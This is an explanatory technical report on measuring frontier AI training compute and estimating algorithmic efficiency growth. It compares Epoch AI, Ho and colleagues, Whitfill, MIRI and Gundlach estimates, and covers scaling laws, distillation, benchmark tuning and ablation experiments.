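Epoch AI's trend measures only the final training run of each model, but most of a developer's research computing goes to other work. Press reports based on documents OpenAI showed investors put its 2024 computing costs at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for running finished models and $1 billion for research. The research figure was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years and counted $2 billion, which brings the research and development total, including training, to $5 billion.

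GPT-4.5 was probably OpenAI's largest final run in that period. It would have cost between about $130 million and $1.2 billion, depending on the values used for its cluster, duration and hourly price. Even the highest estimate is less than a quarter of the $5 billion. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes that most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments. The documents were from September 2024 and included projections for the rest of the year, but the final runs are small enough that moderate errors wouldn't change this conclusion.

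Some experiments are small versions of the final run. Before training its 405-billion-parameter model, Meta trained models with between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP to find the best balance between parameters and data. The largest used less than 1/3,000 of the final run's compute. Other experiments test new methods at a larger scale, and companies rarely say how many they run.

Leaving experiments out can also distort the growth rate. A developer that moves chips from final runs to experiments will appear to have slowed down even if its total research compute is still growing quickly.

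A model can also benefit from compute spent training another model. Meta used its 405-billion-parameter model to improve the smaller Llama models during post-training. By the six-times formula, the 8-billion-parameter version took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a fiftieth of the larger model's compute. Adding all of the larger model's compute to each smaller model's total would count it several times, but leaving it out understates the compute behind the smaller models.

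Reinforcement learning is an increasingly important omission. In this kind of training, a model attempts many problems, and the training software strengthens whatever led to good answers. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's first reasoning models, released from late 2024, used 1% to 30% as much compute for this stage as their base models used for pretraining. Developers then increased reinforcement learning compute so quickly that OpenAI and Anthropic suggested in early 2025 that they could keep up the pace for only one or two years before running short of computing power.

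The six-times formula doesn't work well for reinforcement learning. Producing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about 6. If a model writes 100 answers of equal length and the developer trains it on only 10, writing takes about 200 operations for every 60 used in training. A count based only on the training tokens would miss more than three-quarters of the total.

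Epoch AI left out the AlphaGo systems as untypical because they relied on intensive reinforcement learning and used most of their compute on simulated games. That was a fair description in 2024, when pretraining dominated the compute of large language models. AlphaGo looks less unusual as developers use more compute to have models generate their own training data, which casts some doubt on the decision to exclude it.

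### Why training runs grew faster than chip supply

If the compute used in the largest training runs grows 5 times a year and new computing capacity worldwide grows 2.5 times, other changes must account for the remaining factor of 2. Longer runs contribute a factor of about 1.4. The other factor of about 1.4 must come mostly from single runs using a larger share of the world's chips.

This split is approximate because the two rates cover different periods. A run can also use chips bought in earlier years, so the total stock of chips is arguably a better comparison. That stock roughly tripled in 2025. If it tripled every year, the share used by a single run would need to grow by a factor of only about 1.2 a year.

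Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* supports the smaller figure. It found that training compute had grown 4.8 times a year, but would have grown only 3.2 times a year if every run had lasted one year. The second rate is based on 19 models with a known training duration and has a wide interval of 2.3 to 4.3.

Longer runs eventually stop paying off. Suppose a developer has to finish a model by a certain date and can't change its chips or methods once the run begins. An early start gives more training time, but a later start gives better chips and methods. If the run lasts L years and chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, then:

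useful training by the deadline ∝ L × e^(−gL)

The best length for a training run is 1/g, where g is the combined growth rate of hardware price-performance and algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI assumes that these improve by factors of 1.35 and 3 a year, so g = ln(1.35 × 3) ≈ 1.40 and the best length is about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. On the current trend, the longest runs would reach that limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

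The limit on training run length depends heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency improves, which is one of the least certain rates in the field. If efficiency improves by a factor of only 1.5 a year, the best length doubles to about 17 months. Epoch AI also thinks developers can add new chips partway through a run, which would make a long run less costly.

Developers can't keep devoting a larger share of their chips to a single training run. A developer that already uses 40% of its chips for one run can raise that share at most 2.5-fold, which would leave none for customers or experiments. After that, compute per run can grow only as fast as the developer's total computing power, unless runs get longer.

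Developers can still increase their share of the world's chips for a while. You estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. If they start at 20%, and their capacity quadruples each year while the world's triples, they will have about 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five. Their capacity could then keep quadrupling only if the whole industry more than doubled its capital spending each year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. You thinks this would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

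Cost may become a limit sooner. Epoch AI's dashboard shows the cost of training frontier models growing 3.5 times a year, roughly as expected if compute grows 5 times a year and each dollar buys 40 to 50% more compute every year. The cost of a single model also depends on whether one counts renting the chips or buying them. Renting the chips for Llama 3.1 405B at $2 per chip-hour would have cost about $62 million. Buying 16,384 H100s at the 2024 price of $28,000 each would have cost about $460 million, not counting servers and buildings, but the owner could have used them again.

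Epoch AI calculated in 2025 that if training compute kept growing 4.6-fold a year, the hardware for the largest run would cost $200 billion by 2030. In its conservative scenario, investment levels off at $30 billion.

### What regulators collect

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also document the model's training compute and time, and give this information to the Commission's AI Office on request.

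These records could fill some of the gaps in Epoch AI's database, including the compute used for private synthetic data, which outsiders can rarely estimate. But the Act protects trade secrets and confidential business information. It requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the list doesn't have to include their compute.

Readers could learn little about frontier compute from a list without figures, because models can exceed the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold by very different amounts. Llama 3.1 405B was already at almost four times the threshold in 2024, and Grok 4 was at about 50 times the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model for reasons other than compute, so a listed model may not have crossed the threshold.

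A 2023 US executive order required developers to report models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A month later, xAI released Grok-3, the first model in Epoch AI's database with estimated training compute above that threshold.

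## Estimating algorithmic efficiency from past models

Because nobody can log algorithmic efficiency directly, researchers estimate it as a remainder. They work out how much extra compute the improvement in models would have taken with the old methods, then divide by the extra compute that developers actually used:

growth in algorithmic efficiency = growth in effective compute ÷ growth in training compute

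If this year's models are as good as last year's would have been with 12 times as much compute, but developers used only 4 times as much, then algorithmic efficiency tripled.

Economists measure productivity growth in much the same way, as the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital doesn't explain. Any error in the other quantities ends up in the remainder. If training compute in the example actually grew sixfold, efficiency only doubled. The remainder also includes anything that improves models but is missing from the compute figures, such as better data or help from another model.

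The 12 is the hardest number to find because it describes models that nobody trained. Researchers can get closer to a direct comparison for old, small models, which take little computing power to match. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019. By 2026, better algorithms had cut the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2 by a factor of 700, or about 2.5 a year. But progress may be faster or slower among the largest models.

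### A scaling law with a time trend

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started with a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss (how badly it predicts text) from its size and its training data:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model could avoid, and A, B, α and β are constants.

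To add progress to the formula, Ho and colleagues assumed that parameters and data both become more productive at a steady exponential rate:

- effective parameters = N × e^(a × t)
- effective data = D × e^(b × t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date. If b is 0.69, effective data doubles every year, so a model trained next year on 1 trillion tokens benefits as much from its data as one trained this year on 2 trillion.

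They then put the effective quantities into the scaling law and looked for the values of a and b that best matched the losses of past models. Because training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, the two rates add up:

halving time of the compute needed = ln 2 ÷ (a + b)

For example, if effective data doubled every 12 months and effective parameters every 24 months, the compute needed to reach a given loss would halve every 8 months.

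Ho and colleagues collected results for more than 400 language models on WikiText and Penn Treebank, two long-used collections of English text. About 231 of the models had all the information the formula needs. They compared around 90 versions of the formula by predicting each model's loss from a fit to all the other models.

Their preferred version gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means efficiency grew 2.7 times a year, usually rounded to 3, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. Pooling the ten best versions gave a similar median but a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months, or growth of 1.6 to 256 times a year. Several formulas fit the data almost equally well, and the choice among them adds a lot of uncertainty.

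The estimate also needs a large dataset. About half of the models were transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. When Ho and colleagues used only the models that weren't transformers, the halving time was 8.8 months, but the interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative halving time means that methods got worse, so this dataset was too small to establish that methods had improved.

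The main estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency from 2014 to 2023. Ho and colleagues never saw a gain that large between any two models in their data. They point out that early researchers probably didn't train models with enough compute for such a comparison, but the long-run figure is still an extrapolation.

### Fixing the level of capability

A simpler method is to choose a level of capability and track the least compute used to reach it. Researchers find the first model at that level, then each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. They plot the logarithm of compute against release date, and the slope of the line gives the rate of progress.

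This method makes no assumption about how compute affects capability, but usually leaves only a handful of models on each line. With just two models, the calculation is:

growth per year = (earlier model's compute ÷ later model's compute)^(12 ÷ months between them)

GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. For this pair, the formula gives annual efficiency growth of 5¹², or about 244 million times. The compute gap came from OpenAI and xAI training their models differently at about the same time, not from methods improving that fast.

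Longer lines have a milder form of the same problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 38 benchmarks into one capability score and applied the method to ten overlapping ranges of that score. The median estimate of algorithmic efficiency growth was about 10 times a year, but estimates for individual ranges varied from 2 to 400 times. Moving one range up by 0.1 points, about two months of progress at the frontier, cut its estimate from 300 times a year to 10.

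For image models, the estimated rate of efficiency growth can depend heavily on the accuracy level chosen. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) reports that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy on a standard test halved every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy and every 0.67 months for 88%. Those rates are equivalent to efficiency growing 2.9 times and about 250,000 times per year.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, published the highest recent estimate in Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher fitted trend lines to models from 2023 to 2025, using Epoch AI's compute estimates and a benchmark index from the company Artificial Analysis. The 60× figure is an average of the slopes, weighted by Scher's judgement. The median slope is 16× per year, which is probably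 the better guide because the rate for one capability level was about 30,000× per year.

Errors in compute estimates can also bias this method's results upwards. It selects the models with the least compute, so a model is more likely to end up on the line if its compute estimate is too low. Developers release more models each year, which creates more chances for such an error, so the line could fall even if training methods stayed the same.

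### Separating compute from methods

In their main analysis, Ho and colleagues (2025) used models of different sizes that a developer had trained with the same methods and data. Differences in capability within such a family should come from compute alone. They assumed this relationship:

capability score = k × ln(training compute) + b

The constant k measures how much compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. After finding k from the families, they calculated b for other models and tracked its rise at the frontier:

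growth in efficiency per year = e^(yearly rise in b ÷ k)

Across three families of Meta's Llama models, k averaged 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, so the estimated growth in algorithmic efficiency is a factor of e^1.77, or about 6, a year.

Because k is in the exponent, small differences in it change the growth estimate a lot. The Llama 2 family had a k of 0.20, which gave growth of 4 times a year, while Llama 3.1 had a k of 0.12, which gave 20 times. Ho and colleagues didn't know why Llama 3.1 was so different. They also estimated k from every model with a compute figure, which raised it to 0.22 and cut the growth estimate to 2.7 times a year. That k is probably too high, because models with more compute also tended to have better methods, and this approach attributes the gains from both to compute.

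Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculated the remainder from a different measure of capability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the "time horizon" of each model: the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. Their formula, in logarithmic growth rates, is:

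growth in efficiency = growth in time horizon ÷ ε − growth in training compute

Here ε is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when compute rises by 1%. Whitfill and colleagues put it at about 0.45.

The time horizon has doubled roughly every seven months, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. With an ε of 0.45, compute alone would have had to grow about 14-fold a year to produce that. If compute actually grew 4-fold a year, the remaining factor is about 3.5. With an ε of 0.35, compute would have had to grow 30-fold a year, and the remaining factor would be about 7.5.

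The published estimate was 3.5 times a year, with a 95% interval of 2 to 37. Whitfill and colleagues advise caution because their ε comes from only two model families, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Meta also trained every size of Llama 3 on the same data, so the larger models didn't get the best balance of parameters and data. This makes compute look less useful than it is, so Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for it. Ho and colleagues' k uses unadjusted compute, which may be one reason their estimate is higher.

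### The estimates side by side

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a newer estimate that combines three figures for training with one for the compute needed to run models. The table also includes the personal judgement of Anson Ho, lead author of the 2024 and 2025 papers, from his essay for Epoch AI.

| Estimate | Based on | Growth per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
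| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Scaling law, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.8–6.3×; later 1.5–64× with updated data |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | Capability score and three Llama families | 6× | 2–50× across families |
| Same, fixed capability | Least compute at each level | 10× | 2–400× across levels |
| Same, simple regression | Capability score, compute and date | 20× | 7–40× |
| MIRI, 2025 | Least compute at each level | 16× | 2–200× around an overall guess of 20× |
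| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Time horizons | 3.5× | 2–37× |
| Ho, 2026 | Judgement | 10× | 2–50× |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | Four pooled estimates | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× |

The ranges aren't directly comparable. Some are 95% confidence intervals, the ranges for fixed capability show the spread between capability levels, and the ranges from MIRI and Ho's essay are 80% intervals based on judgement.

Ho's estimate is higher than most because he tries to include all stages of training. He admits that it could change from day to day, but thinks the evidence supports efficiency growth of "several times per year". One of his examples is gpt-oss-20b, a 2025 OpenAI model that took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. That comparison suggests growth of 2 to 5 times a year.

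### Differences between developers

The 2024 scaling-law estimate assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this could badly distort the result, because developers choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work.

If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, the estimated rate of progress will be too low. Their models have a low loss for both reasons, but the formula doesn't account for differences in methods between developers, so the effect of better methods is attributed to data. This overstates the effect of data and leaves less improvement to attribute to progress over time. The estimate can also be too high, because a developer with excellent methods may beat its rivals with a modest amount of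 data and have no reason to use more, which makes data look less effective than it is.

Whitfill tested this with simulated models, using the real dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study and setting the true rate of progress in data efficiency at 45% a year. The fitted rate was 16.5% when the quality of methods and the amount of data were correlated at 0.5, and 93% when they were correlated at −0.5. The size of the error depends on how much methods vary between developers, which Whitfill had to assume, so he warns against relying on the exact numbers.

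Some evidence suggests that the published rate is too high. The scaling law's exponent for data, β, is about 0.37 in experiments that keep methods fixed, but about 0.04 in the 2024 fit. The rate of progress is calculated by dividing by β, so a β that is nine times too small makes the rate nine times too large. If this correction applied to the whole estimate, growth of 2.7 times a year would shrink to about 12% a year.

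Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the exponents could differ for many other reasons. The 2024 study attributed the gap to the size of the models in its data. Ho accepts that the objection is potentially devastating for that study, but replies that quite different approaches also give rates of severalfold a year.

Some of those approaches avoid part of the problem. When k is estimated within a single Llama family, differences in methods can't distort it because the methods don't vary. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) partly solves the problem in another way, by explaining benchmark scores by compute, period and developer, which lets each developer have its own level of efficiency. This accounts for lasting differences between companies, but not for differences between one company's own models. Whitfill thinks his objection applies to almost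 every estimate from past models and would prefer experiments that assign compute or methods at random.

### Missing compute

Outsiders have had to guess the training compute of the leading closed models since about 2024. Cunningham and colleagues identify this as the main weakness of the current data, and they ask companies to publish the figure for their newer models.

It's hard to tell which way the undisclosed models bias the results. If one of them was the first to reach some level of performance, using less compute than the first model on record, the line starts too high and progress looks too fast. If one later reached the same level with less compute than any model on record, the line ends too high and progress looks too slow.

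Post-training causes errors in both directions too. The 2024 study deliberately excluded it, so it misses those gains. The later estimates use scores that reflect post-training, but their compute figures mostly leave it out, so they credit better methods with some of the gains from extra compute. Ho's essay lists individual post-training techniques that improved results as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 30 would, and puts the gain from early reasoning models at roughly 10 times on science and mathematics tests. There is too little public data to work out an annual rate, though Anthropic once gave an informal figure of 3 times a year without explaining it.

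Reasoning models also use more compute to answer each question. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) found that scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, improved only about half as fast when the cost of running the test was held constant. Counting only training compute would make the full improvement look like a gain in efficiency.

### Distillation and catching up

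Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, can make training look extremely efficient. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of a larger model, BERT, with only 3% of the training compute, but that 3% doesn't include the compute used to train BERT.

Ho and colleagues (2025) left known distilled models out of their main analysis. Including them lowered estimated growth only from about 6× a year to about 5×. This is weak evidence that distillation has little effect on the estimate, because developers often don't disclose distillation and some models in the main analysis may have been distilled too.

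Whether to count distillation depends on the question. The MIRI estimate is of "catch-up" progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed for an existing capability falls. An estimate of how soon smaller developers could match today's best model should include distillation, because those developers can use it.

Forecasting the best models requires an estimate of how much more a leading developer can get from the same compute as its methods improve. Distillation helps much less with this than with catching up. If the largest training run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation can produce a similar model with less compute, but it doesn't give the developer a better model for the same 10²⁵ FLOP. Using a catch-up rate to forecast the best models could therefore overstate progress considerably.

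### Tuning to benchmarks

Developers may also train models to do well on popular benchmarks without improving them as much in general. An estimate based on benchmark scores would then exaggerate the gain in efficiency.

Ho and colleagues tested whether optimising for benchmarks inflates estimates of models' capabilities. They compared benchmarks on which at least one of eight major developers had published a score with benchmarks on which none had. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 points higher on the first group, equivalent to two to three months of progress at the frontier. The difference wasn't statistically significant. However, a published score is only a rough sign that developers optimised for a benchmark, and the test was small, comparing 9 benchmarks with 10 others.

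Even a small effect could matter if it grew over time. If tuning had added an extra 0.12 points to scores every year, the true yearly rise in b would be 0.177 instead of 0.297, and efficiency would grow about 2.9 times a year instead of 6. Nothing suggests that tuning has grown that quickly, but these methods strongly magnify small errors in the scores. Ho guesses that tuning should make people slightly more sceptical of fast rates of efficiency growth.

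### Estimates from falling prices

Another way to estimate efficiency is to track the price of running AI models. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available price, then measured how quickly the cost of reaching a given score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. Among models that offered the best value at the time, it fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

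Some of that fall came from competition and cheaper hardware. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these, so providers can't charge much more than their costs. They then divided by the improvement in hardware prices, which left a gain of about 3 times a year. Tadepalli gives this estimate as 3.2, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

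Like the training estimates, this figure is a remainder, so it depends on what the researchers subtract. Gundlach and colleagues used Epoch AI's older estimate that hardware performance per dollar improves about 30% a year. With the newer estimate of 49%, the gain would be about 2.8 times a year. Before any adjustment, prices fell by a factor of 31 a year in the highest score range on GPQA Diamond, but only 1.7 a year in the lowest.

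### Whether agreement is evidence

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that the apparent agreement between three well-known figures is misleading because each measures something different. The figures are the 2024 scaling-law estimate of about 3 times a year, the estimate of 3 times a year from falling prices, and a guess of about 4 times a year by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic.

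The price figure is for running models, not training them. Byrnes thinks most of it comes from distillation, since small models improve whenever there is a better large model to learn from. He attributes most of the scaling-law figure to a few old innovations that save more compute as models get larger.

Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure involves some double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips and its utilisation falls from 60% to 40% because the larger system is harder to coordinate. If its engineers then get utilisation back to 60%, they might call this a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency. But an outsider who assumes constant utilisation has already counted that gain as growth in compute, so multiplying the growth rates of compute and efficiency would count it twice.

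Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core training algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer itself, add up to less than a factor of 10, or about 30% a year. He acknowledges that he has never trained a large language model and wrote the piece quickly. He checks the estimate against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Nanochat costs about $73 to train, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. Byrnes attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware. The remaining factor of 100 is equivalent to a 1.9-fold improvement each year, and he guesses that better data accounts for more of it than better algorithms do.

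Ho doubts that so many approaches would find rapid progress by coincidence. That is a reasonable argument for growth of more than a few per cent a year, but it can't support a particular number. Several of the estimates use the same compute data from Epoch AI, so they could share its errors. Whitfill and colleagues say that their estimate of 3.5 closely matches the 2024 estimate, but only theirs includes gains from post-training. If post-training has helped as much as Ho believes, the two numbers shouldn't match.

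Summaries of this evidence differ widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in algorithmic efficiency at 2 to 6 times a year, close to the 2024 study's original interval. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives 3 to 60 times. The Epoch AI dashboard used to list growth of 3 times a year with a narrow interval. The version updated on 5 November 2026 still names software efficiency as one of the causes of AI progress, but no longer gives a figure for it.

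## Testing algorithmic efficiency by experiment

Researchers can avoid some of the problems with estimates from past models by training their own models. They train one model with an old method and another with a new one, keep everything else the same, and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same loss. The ratio is the new method's compute-equivalent gain. If the old method needs 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP and the new one needs 2 × 10¹⁶, the gain is 3.

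In an experiment like this, researchers know how much compute was used, and differences in skill between developers don't affect the comparison. The main drawback is cost, which has kept the models in public experiments far smaller than the models researchers want to explain.

### Removing one innovation at a time

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed experiments so far, with results revised in November 2026. The researchers wanted to explain the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that the 2024 scaling-law study implied for roughly the decade to 2023.

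The baseline was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a leading design for language models before 2017. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and keeps a running memory of earlier tokens. Early details can fade from that memory, and the chip has to finish one token before it starts the next. A Transformer compares the tokens in a passage directly with each other, so during training a chip can work on all of them at once.

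Gundlach and colleagues built a small modern Transformer and retrained it repeatedly, each time replacing one component with an older version. Most components made little difference. For example, changing how the learning rate falls during training improved efficiency by a factor of less than 1.05. Switching from an old optimizer (SGD) to the current standard (AdamW) improved it by a factor of 1.67. The optimizer is the rule that adjusts a model's parameters during training. Moving a step that rescales the numbers inside the model improved efficiency by a factor of 1.87.

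The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a total of 21.7×, but going from an LSTM to the complete modern Transformer gave only 7.9×. Two changes that both make training more stable, for example, may partly fix the same problem. Multiplying published speedups can therefore greatly overstate the gain from adopting them all.

Some improvements were too hard to test at this scale, so Gundlach and colleagues looked for estimates in other studies. Even with better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs included, the total efficiency gain for small models was less than 100-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

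### A gap that grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a harder target of 4.4. The Transformer is therefore a scale-dependent improvement, meaning that its compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of compute. Refinements to the Transformer since 2017, however, gave about the same gain at every size.

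A second scale-dependent improvement is a change in how developers divide their compute between a larger model and more text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any extra compute to make the model larger. Under their formula, a developer with 100 times as much compute would train a model about 29 times as large on only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that model size and text should grow about equally, or roughly tenfold each in this example. They named their demonstration model Chinchilla, so the change is known as the shift from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling.

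The two recipes give similar results at around 10²⁰ FLOP and then diverge. By the paper's formula, Chinchilla scaling gives a gain of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues took as the compute frontier in 2023. They calculated these gains instead of measuring them, and the calculation assumes that DeepMind's formula for loss is correct.

The reconstructed gains multiply to a total of 3,360, or about 2.1 times a year over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023. The Transformer and Chinchilla scaling account for 88% of this total in log terms, which suit gains that multiply. Those two changes contributed a factor of about 1,270, and everything else contributed only 2.6. The total is still short of the 22,000 it was meant to explain by a factor of 6.5.

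Ho's essay for Epoch AI, written before the revision, gives the total as over 20,000. The study's first version put the gain at 21,400 by 2025 and 6,930 by 2023. Ho's figure is therefore higher than the current one by a factor of about 3 because of its later end date, and by another factor of about 2 because of the revision. The measured gaps between LSTMs and Transformers rose slightly in the revision, from 6.3 and 26 to 7.9 and 29, so the fall in the total must come from how Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated and combined their results.

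### How an old invention can look like new progress

If a gain grows with compute, measured efficiency can keep rising for years after anyone last invented anything. To see why, take the reducible loss, which is the part of the loss above the unavoidable minimum, and suppose it falls with compute C like this:

- old method: A × C^(−a)
- new method: B × C^(−b)

If b is larger than a, the new method improves faster as compute grows. To find how much compute the old method needs to match the new one, set the two losses equal:

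A × C_old^(−a) = B × C_new^(−b)

Solving for C_old shows that it grows in proportion to C_new^(b/a). Dividing by C_new gives the compute-equivalent gain:

gain = C_old ÷ C_new ∝ C_new^(b/a − 1)

Gundlach and colleagues fitted exponents of about 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer, so the Transformer's efficiency gain over the LSTM grows as C_new^0.39, where C_new is the compute used to train the Transformer. If developers train Transformers with 4.2 times as much compute each year, this gain rises by a factor of about 1.7 (4.2^0.39) each year, even if the Transformer's design never changes.

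How fast the gain grows depends on which method's compute is used in the formula. In terms of the old method's compute, the gain grows as C_old^(1 − a/b), or only about 1.5-fold for each 4.2-fold increase in compute. Developers have been scaling up Transformers, not LSTMs, so 1.7 is the better guide to what someone studying real models would see.

The growth rate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever-larger models that all use the same modern mixture-of-experts Transformer design. Their efficiency grows about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but doesn't grow at all against ordinary Transformers, because the paper treats the mixture of experts as a constant twofold gain. Both rates are correct, so a claim that efficiency grows by some factor each year is incomplete unless it gives the baseline and the amount of compute.

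Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses the first version of the study to show how much the efficiency gain depends on compute. Between 2017 and 2025, the gain was 21,400-fold (about 3.5 times a year) if compute grew as it did historically, but only 155-fold (about 1.9 times a year) if compute stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Nearly all of the smaller gain came from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, so a series that started after that switch would show much slower progress.

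### How far the results stretch

The derivation is simple algebra and holds whenever two methods have different exponents. The size of the effect is much less certain, because Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with up to about 10¹⁸ FLOP and LSTMs with less than 10¹⁷, then extrapolated the lines to between 10²² and 10²³.

Small errors in the exponents have a large effect over that range of compute. With the fitted values, the gap between LSTMs and Transformers widens by a factor of about 87 as the Transformer's compute goes from 10¹⁷ to 10²² FLOP. If the Transformer's exponent were 0.095 instead of 0.093, the factor would be about 123. Gundlach and colleagues' sensitivity checks gave ranges of 485 to 35,860 and 17 to 2.16 million for the total gain. Both ranges are too wide for the estimate of 3,360 to be precise.

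The exponents also depend on how well the researchers tuned each model. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, was standard for LSTMs when datasets were small. Turning it off cut the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. Gundlach and colleagues found little earlier research on scaling LSTMs, and they acknowledge that better settings could shrink the gap or change its slope. Their Transformer exponent is easier to check against other studies. One group found values between 0.092 and 0.106, though DeepMind's Chinchilla study, which used different data and a different way of splitting text, found 0.154.

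Real systems from 2017 provide a rough check. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) compares the first Transformers with the best earlier translation systems. The smaller Transformer took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and did at least as well as a system that took 7.7 × 10¹⁹, a gain of about 23-fold. A larger one matched a system that took about 52 times as much compute. In the first version of their study, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated a gain of about 91-fold for that year. The results support a large gap at a scale well beyond the LSTM experiments, but suggest that the extrapolation may be too high. The check is rough because the older systems were not all LSTMs and the test was translation quality instead of loss.

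### Gains that grow and gains that shrink

Sanderson and colleagues also trained two versions of a small GPT-2-style model themselves. They ran each for 50,000 steps and recorded how many it took to match the baseline's loss. A gain below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

| Change | Gain with about 50 million parameters | Gain with about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation (rescales numbers inside the model) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
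| Rotary embeddings (encode each token's position) | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention (runs attention faster on a GPU) | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (compares fewer tokens) | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues call the first three changes "compute-independent" because they helped at both sizes. But their combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, so the smaller model's gain would have poorly predicted the larger one's. The last two changes went from clearly harmful to nearly neutral, which is consistent with scale-dependent improvements.

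These gains overlapped much less than those in Gundlach and colleagues' study. Multiplying the three separate gains for the smaller model gives 3.65, close to the measured 3.48. The experiment is too limited to show which pattern is typical, because it covers only two model sizes and the runs stopped long before the roughly 600,000 steps of full training. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a lower loss than the baseline, which is hard to reconcile with a gain below 1. The small differences in the table may therefore not mean much.

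Other research has found gains that shrink with scale. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested ten optimizers and found that the fastest were 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW for models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as efficient for models with 1.2 billion. Earlier claims of up to twofold speedups often came from comparing a new optimizer with a poorly tuned old one.

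Gundlach and colleagues may, however, have underestimated the gain from mixture-of-experts designs. They treat it as constant and at most 2×, but Forethought cites one study that found a gain of about 7× at 10²² FLOP and another that found about 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP. In both studies, the gain grew with compute. The two estimates are far apart, but if either is right, scale-dependent changes explain even more of the progress than Gundlach and colleagues calculated.

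### Better data as the main cause

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on text from one dataset, so they could not measure how much better data helps. They instead assumed a gain of about 3x, based on the literature, because most common web datasets in one large comparison were within a factor of 3 of each other.

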